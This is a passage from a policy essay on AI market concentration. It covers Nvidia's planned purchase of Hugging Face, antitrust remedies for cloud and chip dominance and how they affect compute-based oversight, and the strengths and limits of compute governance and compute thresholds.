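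Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired its top executives, but did not buy the company. In March 2026, two Democratic senators asked whether Nvidia had designed the deal this way to escape antitrust law, according to *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

In Europe, the first obstacle is again a threshold. A merger normally needs the European Commission's approval only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, and Hugging Face earns far less than that worldwide. The Commission faced the same difficulty in 2024 when Nvidia sought to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among AI chips. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression group, warned that Nvidia might deny the software to competing chip makers or tie it to its own chips.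 The Commission reviewed the deal and approved it without a full investigation. Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* attacked that decision. Nvidia went to court over whether the Commission had the right to review the deal, and judgment is due in December 2026. A win for Nvidia could make it harder for the Commission to review a purchase of Hugging Face.

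Ten civil-society organisations have asked European competition authorities for an investigation. Their main argument, which Bologa quotes, is that open models could free Europe from dependence on a few American model developers, but that if Nvidia steers those models towards its own products, Europe will have exchanged dependence on models for dependence on chips. Widder, Whittaker and West make the same argument in general terms. This deal makes it more concrete because the company that supplies the compute would also own the place where people get the open models.

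Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to the whole AI industry, that people may upload and download whatever models they choose, that other chip makers will keep their support, and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware. The first three promises are in the company's regulatory filing, while the fourth rests on a statement by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026). The site sensibly proposes checking, a year after the sale, whether a model built for AMD or Intel chips can still be uploaded, downloaded and run on equal terms. The promises mostly rule out exclusion, and have much less bearing on defaults, search rankings or how quickly engineers fix a fault that affects only AMD's customers.

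Events in November showed how much the promises depend on one person. Huang left the post on 12 November, and Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) described uncertainty about whether Nvidia would keep backing open models. Delangue publicly renewed his commitment. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and he returned to work on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of 4 December, regulators had not yet cleared the sale, which the companies expected to complete in the first half of 2027.

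Nvidia has reasons to keep its word. Models are files, so a developer who dislikes the new owner can post them elsewhere in an afternoon. But 18 million people would find it harder to move together, and each has reason to stay where the others are. Nvidia could therefore favour its own chips slightly without losing many users, though heavy favouritism would probably drive many away. Even slight favouritism might be enough to hurt a rival chip maker, which needs developers to find its product as easy to use as Nvidia's.

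### From economic to political power

Besides prices, anti-monopoly writers worry about corporate influence over government and research. *Artificial Power* describes companies that lobby for electricity for their data centres, seek public subsidies and military contracts, and present regulation as a threat to innovation or to America's race with China. Governments that buy AI from these companies, or count on their investment, are then less willing to restrain them. The companies also influence what experts know, through their large presence at machine-learning conferences and their control of the computers that researchers need. At the Justice Department's workshop, another investor, Venky Ganesan, asked whether academics could do unbiased research with so little access to expensive chips. Korinek and Vipra, who are more cautious about present harm, also warn that if AI becomes much more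 powerful, concentration in this market could bring an unprecedented accumulation of wealth and power.

Some critics include AI safety policy in this complaint. George told the workshop that large companies were steering regulation towards "safety-ism", and called many such efforts a blatant attempt at regulatory capture. He argued that costly rules suit firms that can afford compliance departments. George's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups that such rules would burden, so he had an interest too. The mechanism he described is still plausible, and it gives safety researchers a reason to care who writes the rules they propose.

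The Nvidia case gives mixed evidence of how strong this political influence is in practice. President Trump has held Nvidia shares and awarded Huang the National Medal of Science, as 鲍 notes. When Reuters asked about the inquiry, the Justice Department replied that it would keep prioritising the "advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. Yet the department's staff have continued the investigation from one administration into the next, and there is no sign that Trump has intervened. The department has also beaten Google in court over search and advertising. Wealth gets these companies a hearing that almost nobody else gets, but it has not made them immune from enforcement, and nobody has measured how far their influence goes beyond that hearing.

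### The case for waiting

Barnett takes his title from the 2002 film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. He argues that regulators are treating AI companies the same way. In his view, they began investigating within about two years of ChatGPT's release, before any harm to competition could have appeared, because they assume that digital markets always end in monopoly. He responds by listing companies that lost their lead, including Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm. The share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71 per cent in 2014–15 to 32 per cent in 2022. A federal judge accepted a similar point in November 2025, when he rejected the Federal Trade Commission's monopoly case against Meta largely because TikTok and YouTube had become serious competitors.

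The theory Barnett mainly criticizes is "monopoly leverage", the idea that a firm can use dominance in one market to take over another. Suppose customers will pay $100 for a chip and the software to run it, and competing suppliers sell the software for $10. A monopoly chip maker can charge $90 for the chip. If it forces customers to take its own software as well, it still collects only $100 and now has to write the software. Economists of the Chicago school concluded that a monopolist usually gains nothing by expanding into a second market, so when it does expand, the likely reason is efficiency. Barnett accepts that leverage can do harm in particular circumstances but thinks regulators rarely show that they exist.

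One of the exceptions fits Hugging Face rather well. In the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, which Barnett cites, the government said that Microsoft had obstructed the Netscape browser because such software might one day make Windows less necessary. The browser threatened the Windows monopoly regardless of how much profit it earned. A platform that made every model run equally well on every chip would threaten CUDA in the same way, and Nvidia might pay 86 times revenue to own it. Nvidia might also pay that much because it expects the platform to grow, as does Delangue, who hopes for 100 million users within a few years. Internal documents could help show which motive explains the price, and the Justice Department can demand them.

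AI prices support Barnett's side better than his own examples from older markets such as books and music, because AI has become cheaper much faster. Stanford University's *AI Index* (2025) found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (pieces of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. New competitors have also kept entering the market. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, has released open models that rival the leading American ones on benchmarks at a much lower cost, according to Fortune's August report. Falling prices and new competitors make it unlikely that the industry is already exploiting its customers.

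The evidence is weaker for compute itself. Those prices fell mainly at the model stage, partly because engineers learned to get the same result from less computation, and investors were covering heavy losses at the time. Barnett's survey of the industry finds that no firm is the sole source of any component, but it starts with AI chips and so leaves out ASML's monopoly one step earlier in the supply chain. It also counts suppliers without weighing them, which treats AMD and Intel as comparable to Nvidia. Barnett takes the $98.7 billion raised by independent model developers as a sign that capital is no barrier to entry, but the sum could just as easily show how high the barrier is, particularly since some of the money came from the cloud companies.

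He also concedes the most important point here, that concentration is greatest at the chip and cloud stages because entry there costs so much. His detailed evidence concerns partnerships between platforms and model developers, and it is a strong argument against breaking those up on suspicion. It has little bearing on Nvidia's sales methods or its purchase of Hugging Face.

The comparison to the film doesn't fit mergers either. American law forbids a merger whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially, so Congress asked officials to predict. The AI Now essay gives a practical reason to do so: authorities let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp when neither had much revenue, and found years later that they could not easily undo it. Wrongly blocking a sale of Hugging Face would cost its shareholders a large premium and its users some investment, while wrongly approving one could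 help protect the most concentrated part of the chip market for years. That difference justifies examining the deal carefully before it closes, even for someone who agrees with Barnett about the partnerships.

### If the boom ends

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, warns that a bust like those of the railway age could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Some people instead expect a crash to reduce concentration, since companies that have overspent would lose their lead. The railway history supports Wheeler's view. In the depression that began in 1893, railways with about a quarter of America's track went into receivership, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan merged many of them into a few large systems.

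AI companies are similarly split between strong and weak. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have profitable businesses in retail, software and advertising that would carry them through a few bad years, while AI laboratories and specialist cloud companies depend on new investment or loans. The AI Now Institute argues in *Artificial Power* that the largest companies benefit from the data-centre boom even if AI disappoints, because they will still own the buildings and computers.

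A crash can also help newcomers. After the telecoms collapse of 2001, bankrupt companies' fibre-optic cable sold for a fraction of what it had cost, and a generation of internet firms used the cheap capacity to grow. AI chips would help newcomers less. They lose their value within years, while cable lasts for decades, so a newcomer would have to raise money quickly, when investors were least willing to lend. Competition law would also work against newcomers. American authorities may allow a merger they would otherwise oppose if the target is about to fail and no less harmful buyer has come forward, and in a crash the hyperscalers may be the only buyers with cash.

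## Choosing remedies for concentration and testing what they do to oversight

Governments can block a merger, make a company treat its customers equally, bar it from owning two stages of the supply chain, or split it into competitors. They can also build public computing capacity, which takes nothing away from any company but costs public money. AI safety researchers worry that such remedies would spread compute among more owners and leave regulators with more companies to watch. A simple test is to count, before and after the remedy, the companies that hold enough chips to train a frontier model.

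The American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) offer the fullest programme of remedies in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They prefer rules set in advance to lawsuits after the fact because the industry's structure changes much more slowly than its products, and because waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves. The Open Markets Institute made overlapping proposals to the Trump administration in its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025).

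### Merger control

An authority that reviews a merger can approve it, approve it on conditions or block it. The Open Markets Institute wants American agencies to use existing merger law against partnerships as well as purchases, which would cover deals like Amazon's with Anthropic.

Regulators have already stopped one large deal in the compute supply chain, Nvidia's $40 billion bid for Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to chip makers. Belfield and Hua describe the case in a 2023 workshop paper that expands their Verfassungsblog essay. Nvidia promised to keep Arm neutral, but the European Commission found the promise inadequate and opened an in-depth investigation. It feared that Arm's customers would stop sharing confidential plans with Arm if a competitor owned it, and that Nvidia would steer Arm's research towards its own products. American and British authorities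 also opposed the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it.

Belfield and Hua explain why regulators are in a strong position in such cases. Chip companies sell worldwide, so a merger usually needs approval in several places, and one refusal can stop it because the companies can rarely exclude a single country from the deal. Merger contracts also set dates after which either side may withdraw, so a long investigation is sometimes enough to stop a merger. Nvidia's promises about Hugging Face resemble those the Commission rejected for Arm, and regulators may well want firmer commitments this time.

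Merger control easily passes the safety test because blocking a deal adds no holder of compute. The one awkward case is a merger between two owners of large clusters, since allowing it would leave a safety regulator with one fewer company to oversee. But the argument for compute governance is based on the current number of companies and doesn't depend on that number falling.

### Equal access and easier switching

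An equal-access rule lets a cloud company keep developing models but requires it to offer competitors the same service at the same price. Narechania and Sitaraman take the idea from utility law, under which companies had to publish their prices and charge everyone the published rate. Without the rule on prices, a provider could agree to serve a competitor and then set a price the competitor couldn't afford. They would apply the rule to chip designers and factories too, at least while chips are scarce.

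The Open Markets Institute proposes regulating the cloud as a public utility, partly to protect speech. Amazon cut off WikiLeaks in 2010 and the right-wing social network Parler in 2021, and customers banned by a large cloud company have few alternatives.

Equal access is hard to enforce, because a competitor can seldom tell favouritism from a shortage and may be afraid to complain about a company it depends on. Interoperability rules instead make it easier to leave that company. American regulators, for example, made telephone companies let customers keep their numbers when they switched to a competitor. Equivalent rules for clouds would end charges for moving data out and require common interfaces that let software written for one cloud run on another. Gahntz lists cheaper switching among the few policies that would help in all or most of his four scenarios.

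Britain spent three years examining its cloud market and ended with voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft. In July 2025, an inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended that the authority consider giving the two companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them (CMA, *Cloud services market investigation*). *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the CMA's board accepted the commitments instead in March 2026. The CMA's chair, a former Amazon executive, took no part in the decision. The Balanced Economy, a non-profit group, objected that such commitments tend to be "overly general and difficult to enforce".

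The commitments have nevertheless had some effect. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had dropped their fees for customers who move data to another provider and had connected their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's. The authority still wants customers to be able to manage logins across clouds more easily. In November it began asking developers about this and about Kubernetes, a common program for running applications on many machines, according to *Business software and cloud services* (CMA, 2026). Some of the credit belongs to the European Union, whose Data Act abolishes switching fees from 2027, so Amazon and Microsoft would soon have had to drop them for European customers anyway.

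Britain may still impose binding rules on Microsoft's business software. Kirkwood notes that the CMA found Microsoft charges more for its software on Amazon's and Google's clouds than on its own, which gives customers who already need the software a reason to choose Microsoft's cloud. The CMA has proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software and expects to decide by February 2027.

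The EU went further on 8 December 2026, when it named Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, its law for dominant online platforms. They are the first cloud services to come under the law. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, proprietary technical features make it hard for businesses to leave, and large investments in AI reinforce the companies' position. The companies have six months to comply, so nobody can judge the results before mid-2027. The Commission is still considering whether the cloud market needs extra rules, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft Azure, AWS to face extra EU competition checks*.

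None of these measures changes who owns the chips in Amazon's or Microsoft's data centres, but they could make oversight harder in smaller ways. A duty to serve every customer would need an exception for those who fail a safety check, and the regulator would have to stop cloud providers from using it to turn away competitors. Easier switching would also help a customer divide suspicious work among several providers so that no provider sees all of it. Large training runs are hard to divide this way, but other work is easier.

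A rule requiring equal access to chips is a bigger problem for safety researchers. If Nvidia could not favour its largest customers during a shortage, more chips would go to smaller buyers, and more of those buyers would end up with sizeable clusters. The rule could therefore disperse compute further than some break-ups would, even though it sounds much milder.

### Separating clouds from laboratories

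The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. This removed their reason to favor their own freight. Lawyers call such a rule structural separation, and Narechania and Sitaraman propose applying it between cloud computing and the stages that depend on it. Cloud companies would sell computation much as a utility sells electricity. Structural separation is easier to enforce than a rule requiring equal access, because regulators only have to check whether a company owns a forbidden business.

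Other proposals would separate different parts of the industry. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several options, including keeping cloud companies out of the AI model market, making the large technology companies sell their clouds, and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) puts structural separation first in its blueprint for federal legislation. The Open Markets Institute would have enforcers order the sale of a cloud business after finding monopolistic behaviour.

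No government has yet separated an AI laboratory from a cloud provider. American supporters of the idea point to health care, where Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley have proposed a ban on vertical integration. Pincock, in *The Corner Newsletter*, presents their bill as an example of how Congress can break up companies. The bill has not become law, and the technology companies will resist anything similar. In 2025 Google was preparing to argue in its antitrust case that structural separation would harm national security, according to the AI Now Institute.

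Suppose that five companies each own a cloud and an AI laboratory. Separating the clouds from the laboratories creates ten companies, but the five cloud companies still hold all the chips, so an inspector looking for large training runs visits the same five owners. If an authority instead leaves the laboratories where they are and makes each company hand half its data centres to a new competitor, there are again ten companies, but all ten hold compute and the inspector has to visit all of them.

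| Remedy | Companies | Holders of compute | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Separate clouds from laboratories | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Split each cloud in two | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Do both | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Separating AI laboratories from cloud providers might even help the inspector. A laboratory that shares an owner with its cloud provider can keep a whole training run inside one company. After separation, the provider's bills record how much computation the laboratory bought, and the provider's managers have less reason to conceal what the laboratory does, although they would not want to lose a large customer.

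The number of holders stays at five only if the rule also stops laboratories from owning data centres. A laboratory that has lost its parent's machines has good reason to buy its own, and if all five did so, there would be ten holders. Independent clouds would also look for new customers, so the number of laboratories would probably grow. Supporters of separation want that growth, but for a safety regulator it is a drawback, though a tolerable one if the new laboratories train on machines the regulator already monitors.

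Real companies fit the example imperfectly. Meta develops models and owns many chips but has no cloud business, so separating clouds from models would not affect it. xAI built Colossus for itself and then rented it to Anthropic, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that makes xAI a cloud company.

A separated cloud could still favour some laboratories over others, perhaps the ones that pay most. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore want equal-access rules as well as separation. A government that adopted both would need a regulator to enforce them.

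### Splitting the clouds

A horizontal break-up turns one company into several that do the same thing. Belfield and Hua give the example of splitting a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centres, adjusted for quality. The example supports their argument that compute suits remedies better than talent or data, since engineers can resign rather than move to the new company and two datasets of the same size may differ greatly in value. The comparison is fair, but the split would be harder than it sounds because a cloud also depends on shared control software, long electricity contracts and the engineers who might resign.

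The best-known American precedent is the 1984 break-up of the telephone company AT&T, which combined both kinds of remedy. It separated long-distance from local service and divided local service among seven regional companies. Each regional company had its own territory, so customers still had only one local supplier. An authority that split a cloud provider by region could repeat that mistake.

Breaking up the largest owners of AI compute would add to the places regulators have to oversee, because every company produced by a realistic break-up could still train a frontier model. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 14.2 million H100-equivalents, an average of 2.84 million each. Splitting each in half would create ten companies with an average of 1.42 million. That is more than the 1.19 million Anthropic was using at the time, so a company of that size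 could support a frontier laboratory. An authority would have to split the five into 71 companies to reduce each to 200,000 chips, the size of Colossus in March 2025.

The loss of safety depends on how likely each owner is to evade inspectors. Suppose each owner has a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of hiding a dangerous training run in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent with five owners and 18 per cent with ten. This assumes that the owners act independently and that inspectors watch ten as closely as five. The example also exaggerates the change, because other owners already have 29 per cent of the world's AI compute, and a regulator has to consider the larger ones among them too.

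Horizontal break-up is therefore the remedy that conflicts most directly with compute governance. Market shares also give it weak support, because concentration in AI chip ownership is below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Few people are asking for this remedy. Narechania and Sitaraman do not propose it for the cloud, and the Open Markets Institute is mainly concerned with companies whose different businesses conflict.

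A register of large data centres would serve both of Belfield and Hua's concerns, because it would show who has market power and who could train a dangerous model. But an authority has to count the right chips. Their original Verfassungsblog essay gave Intel 62 per cent of the GPU market and Nvidia 20 per cent. Such figures include the modest graphics processors inside ordinary computers, and an authority relying on them would have almost completely missed Nvidia's dominance in AI.

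Belfield and Hua also warn that safety measures can restrict competition. If chip makers agree on security features for AI chips, a badly designed agreement could shut out new companies, for instance by requiring technology that only existing companies own. A standard that new companies could meet on reasonable terms would raise much less concern.

### Public compute

Public compute is computing capacity that a government funds or runs for researchers, public bodies or smaller firms. Narechania and Sitaraman describe it as a "public option", a government service that people can use in place of a private one. Private companies have to match its price, while their competition keeps the public service from becoming complacent. They cite Minneapolis, where the city's waste collection became more productive after private collectors began competing with it. They also suggest a research cloud that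 universities, non-profits and government would own as a co-operative.

The main American scheme is the National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024, using federal supercomputers along with computing time and services from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Narechania and Sitaraman found the plans vague about who would own the permanent version. The official blueprint called for at least one large machine-learning supercomputer but did not make clear that the government would run it, and a 2023 bill to establish the resource included commercial clouds. That Congress ended without passing the bill. The AI Now Institute complains that President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum recast the pilot as a project for national competitiveness, when its original purpose was to counterbalance the large companies.

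California is at an earlier stage. Its AI safety law SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, provides for a public cloud cluster called CalCompute. Under the law, a consortium is to propose a framework for the cluster by 1 January 2027, but only if that work receives separate funding. The same law requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so legislators evidently saw no contradiction between spreading access to compute and monitoring the companies that have most of it.

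Public compute schemes are tiny compared with industry spending. The federal task force that designed the National AI Research Resource asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend that much about every 31 hours in 2026. A scheme of this size could give academics machines they would otherwise lack, but it could not lower the price of training a frontier model.

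Governments could have more influence through what they already buy. In May 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to make the US Department of Defense's new AI and cloud contracts protect competition. The department had by then awarded $9 billion in cloud contracts to Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Subsidies offer a similar opportunity, but governments can easily miss it. The $52.7 billion American chip programme of 2022 aimed for at least two large clusters of factories, but Narechania and Sitaraman point out that it did not commit to having two independent companies run them.

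Public compute raises a serious safety question only if it grows into a government project to build frontier models. A public supercomputer adds one holder of compute, and the government can inspect a machine that it controls. Researchers who test other people's models for dangers could use it too. The Open Markets Institute also suggests networks of smaller facilities, which would add many holders, though none with enough chips for a frontier model.

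### How anti-monopoly and ethics writers answer the safety worry

Anti-monopoly and AI ethics writers also dispute the worry itself, arguing that dominant firms drive the race that safety researchers fear. The Open Markets Institute says that AI companies gain an advantage by breaking privacy, copyright and labour law, which produces a "race to the bottom". The AI Now Institute criticises the industry's political conduct, noting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later the company was lobbying against SB 1047. This Californian bill would have required documentation and safety reviews for a narrow class of advanced models. Much of the industry fought it, Anthropic eventually gave it only hedged support, and the governor vetoed it.

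The best argument that these remedies would help oversight is that a regulator with only five companies to watch still needs legal power over them, and large companies are good at preventing legislators from granting it. But smaller companies would not necessarily race less. Laboratories hurry because they fear that a competitor will get there first, and most of these remedies are meant to produce more competitors. A laboratory without a rich parent company may hurry more, since it has no other profits to live on. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* includes an example that weakens its own argument. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, surprised the American giants with a model that used a fraction of their resources, and the paper says that its launch helped to raise "the temperature in the AI arms race".

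The AI Now Institute also argues that present harms deserve priority. It says that fear of human extinction dominated policy in 2023 and drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, when governments could have been enforcing existing law. It adds that safety work then brought officials and companies closer together, because most of it was voluntary and companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI helped set the standards. The complaint about voluntary standards is fair, and many safety researchers would agree with it. The argument about priority shows only that governments neglected present harms. The institute quotes a speech in which Kamala Harris, then vice-president, pressed for attention to present harms, but in the same passage she called the existential threats "profound" and said they demanded global action.

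Concentration can be dangerous in itself. The Open Markets Institute points out that hospitals, banks and government services increasingly depend on a handful of companies, so one failure or foreign attack could damage them all. Compute governance doesn't reduce this risk. More suppliers would, but separating clouds from laboratories doesn't add any. The danger is therefore a reason to favour horizontal break-up or a substantial public cloud, which do add holders of compute. On this point the two camps want opposite things, and a government would have to decide whether it worries more about a cloud failing or about one operating without oversight.

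The remaining answer is that legal liability and bright-line rules work in an industry of any size. A ban on releasing certain models before outside testing would bind fifty developers as well as five. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest either requiring a licence for every user or holding cloud or model providers liable for what their customers do, which would push providers to screen those customers. They admit that the cost of compliance could keep new companies out. They also recommend these measures because all users have to pass through the same few stages, so their proposal relies on chokepoints more than the general argument does.

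Liability is also a weak deterrent for companies too small to pay for the damage they cause. A developer with $10 billion in assets that causes $100 billion of damage can pay only a tenth of it, and break-ups would create more such developers. Bright-line rules avoid this problem if regulators penalize breaches before anyone is hurt. But regulators must first discover that someone is training a forbidden model, and a company that intends to break the rule will not tell them.

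## Judging whether compute can carry oversight of AI

A developer that hides a forbidden training run from regulators still needs thousands of chips, a large building and as much electricity as a town. Sastry and colleagues argue for compute governance because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They compare compute on each of these four properties with the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

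### Compute compared with data and algorithms

Outsiders can find a large cluster more easily than a dataset or an algorithm, which fits on a few disks. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and storage, and its builders need permits and a grid connection. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite photographs also cannot show which models are running in a building, so a regulator needs the owner's records to find out.

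Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse to rent it out. Two people also cannot use the same computing power at once. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can copy one for free once a researcher publishes it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Officials can also count chips, and each type has a known speed and memory. They can count the words in a dataset but cannot easily measure its quality, and nobody has a good unit for talent. Sastry and colleagues grade each input, and the finished model, on all four properties:

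| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These grades are judgements rather than measurements. The low grades for finished models help explain why Sastry and colleagues want regulators to start oversight before a model exists.

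### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

A government could use compute for visibility and allocation. Visibility means knowing who is building advanced AI, for example through reports from cloud companies or an international register of chips. Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government might subsidise defensive research, spread capacity to other countries, slow AI down as a whole or join other governments in one large project.

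Enforcement means stopping people who break the rules. A cloud company could cut off a customer, or chip makers could limit how many chips a buyer can connect. More drastically, a very large training run could require approval from several parties before it starts, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call the technical forms of enforcement highly speculative, and disagree among themselves about which of these ideas are desirable. They make a much firmer case for visibility, which can start with public information and ordinary company reports.

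### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare AI development to uranium processing. Miners produce uranium ore, which is processed into yellowcake and then enriched for use in reactors or bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models that may be safe or dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors can monitor them. Nuclear inspectors track who makes the material and where it goes. They concentrate on enrichment because a country's enrichment capacity determines its "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could make enough fuel for one weapon. An AI regulator could similarly estimate how soon the owner of a cluster could train a model of a given size.

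The parallel between AI chips and uranium is inexact. Chips process data as centrifuges process uranium, so a chip is more like the centrifuge than the uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so border officials cannot detect them the way they detect nuclear material. A capable model also has thousands of uses, while enriched uranium has only a few. The most damaging difference is that a trained model can be copied. Someone who steals the design of a nuclear weapon still has to find the uranium, but someone who obtains a model's parameters can skip the training.

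### Fifty suppliers or three

Chips and data centres would still be detectable, excludable and quantifiable if many more companies made or owned them. A hypothetical supply chain with fifty equal suppliers at every stage, instead of about three, helps show what concentration adds.

The regulator would keep most of its visibility. If one cloud company in fifty refused to report its large customers, the regulator would still see 98 per cent of the capacity, though the missing 2 per cent could be enough for a dangerous training run. It would need more inspectors, but tax authorities collect reports from far more than fifty firms. The government could also still subsidise compute, and might pay less for what it bought.

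Refusing compute to someone would be much harder with many suppliers, because a ban works only if every supplier observes it. If each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of selling to a banned buyer in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 6 per cent with three suppliers and 64 per cent with fifty. Restricting the supply of chips to slow AI down has the same weakness. So does building controls into chips, since buyers who dislike the controls will look for a maker that leaves them out.

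The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, tries to control goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues cite this to show that compute should be easier to control, since some stages of its production have only one company. But nuclear weapons have spread slowly despite all those manufacturers, so refusing to supply a technology can work with more than three suppliers if their governments cooperate. Having few suppliers helps by reducing the number of governments that must agree.

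Controlling the supply of compute requires only one stage of the supply chain to be concentrated. Even fifty competing cloud companies would depend on chips made with ASML's machines, so a government with authority over ASML could restrict the supply of new chips. That authority wouldn't affect chips already in data centres. To stop a training run already under way, the government would need the cooperation of the cloud company hosting it.

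### Cheaper training

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of oversight. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The computation per dollar that chips provided roughly doubled every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these trends cut costs about thirteenfold in two years.

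Pilz, Heim and Brown write AI performance as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), where i is the dollars a developer invests, fₕ converts dollars into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance, p. As both functions improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it (the "access effect"), and a given budget buys better performance (the "performance effect"). They adapted both ideas from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to data.

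Suppose a model with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls tenfold every two years. A leading laboratory can spend $1 billion on a training run, a large company $100 million and a university group $1 million.

| | Cost of the capability | Who can afford it | Cost today of what the laboratory's $1 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1 billion | Laboratory | $1 billion |
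| In 2 years | $100 million | Laboratory and company | $10 billion |
| In 6 years | $1 million | All three | $1 trillion |

The company gets the dangerous capability after two years, but by then the laboratory can train a model that would cost $10 billion today. In practice, leaders have also widened the gap by raising their budgets faster than everyone else and keeping their best algorithms secret. The gap narrows if performance reaches a ceiling. A program that already reads handwriting with 99 per cent accuracy cannot improve much, so others catch up.

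A regulator that watches only the largest training runs will keep seeing the most capable models, and will usually see new dangers when they first appear, but it will eventually miss some models that have a particular dangerous capability. Compute oversight should therefore keep working against dangers from the newest and least understood models for as long as larger training runs keep producing better ones. If the danger is that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the oversight provides time to prepare. To track every model with that ability, the regulator would have to watch more developers each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 81 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028.

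### Whether compute measures risk

The best-known case against using compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, called compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere had a stake in the question and used her essay in a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, but her evidence still deserves an answer.

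She shows that a model's size is an unreliable guide to its ability. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Some of this improvement comes from better data and from distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one.

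Researchers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will guess the next piece of text, but they are much worse at forecasting when it will acquire a particular skill. Their forecasts of skills are often based on fewer than a hundred models. A count of operations also doesn't distinguish a model with safety training from one without it.

Hooker's other main objection concerns computation after training. Developers can let a model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. The gains have limits, since someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to make good use of most of it. The extra computation also needs chips, so the problem weakens training thresholds more than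 it weakens oversight of data centres, though a regulator would have to watch who runs models on a large scale as well as who trains them.

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with one that changes each year. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combines compute with tests of ability and risk, then examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. This would keep regulators' workload predictable, but developers could not know before training whether their models would be examined, and regulators would need test results for every model to rank them.

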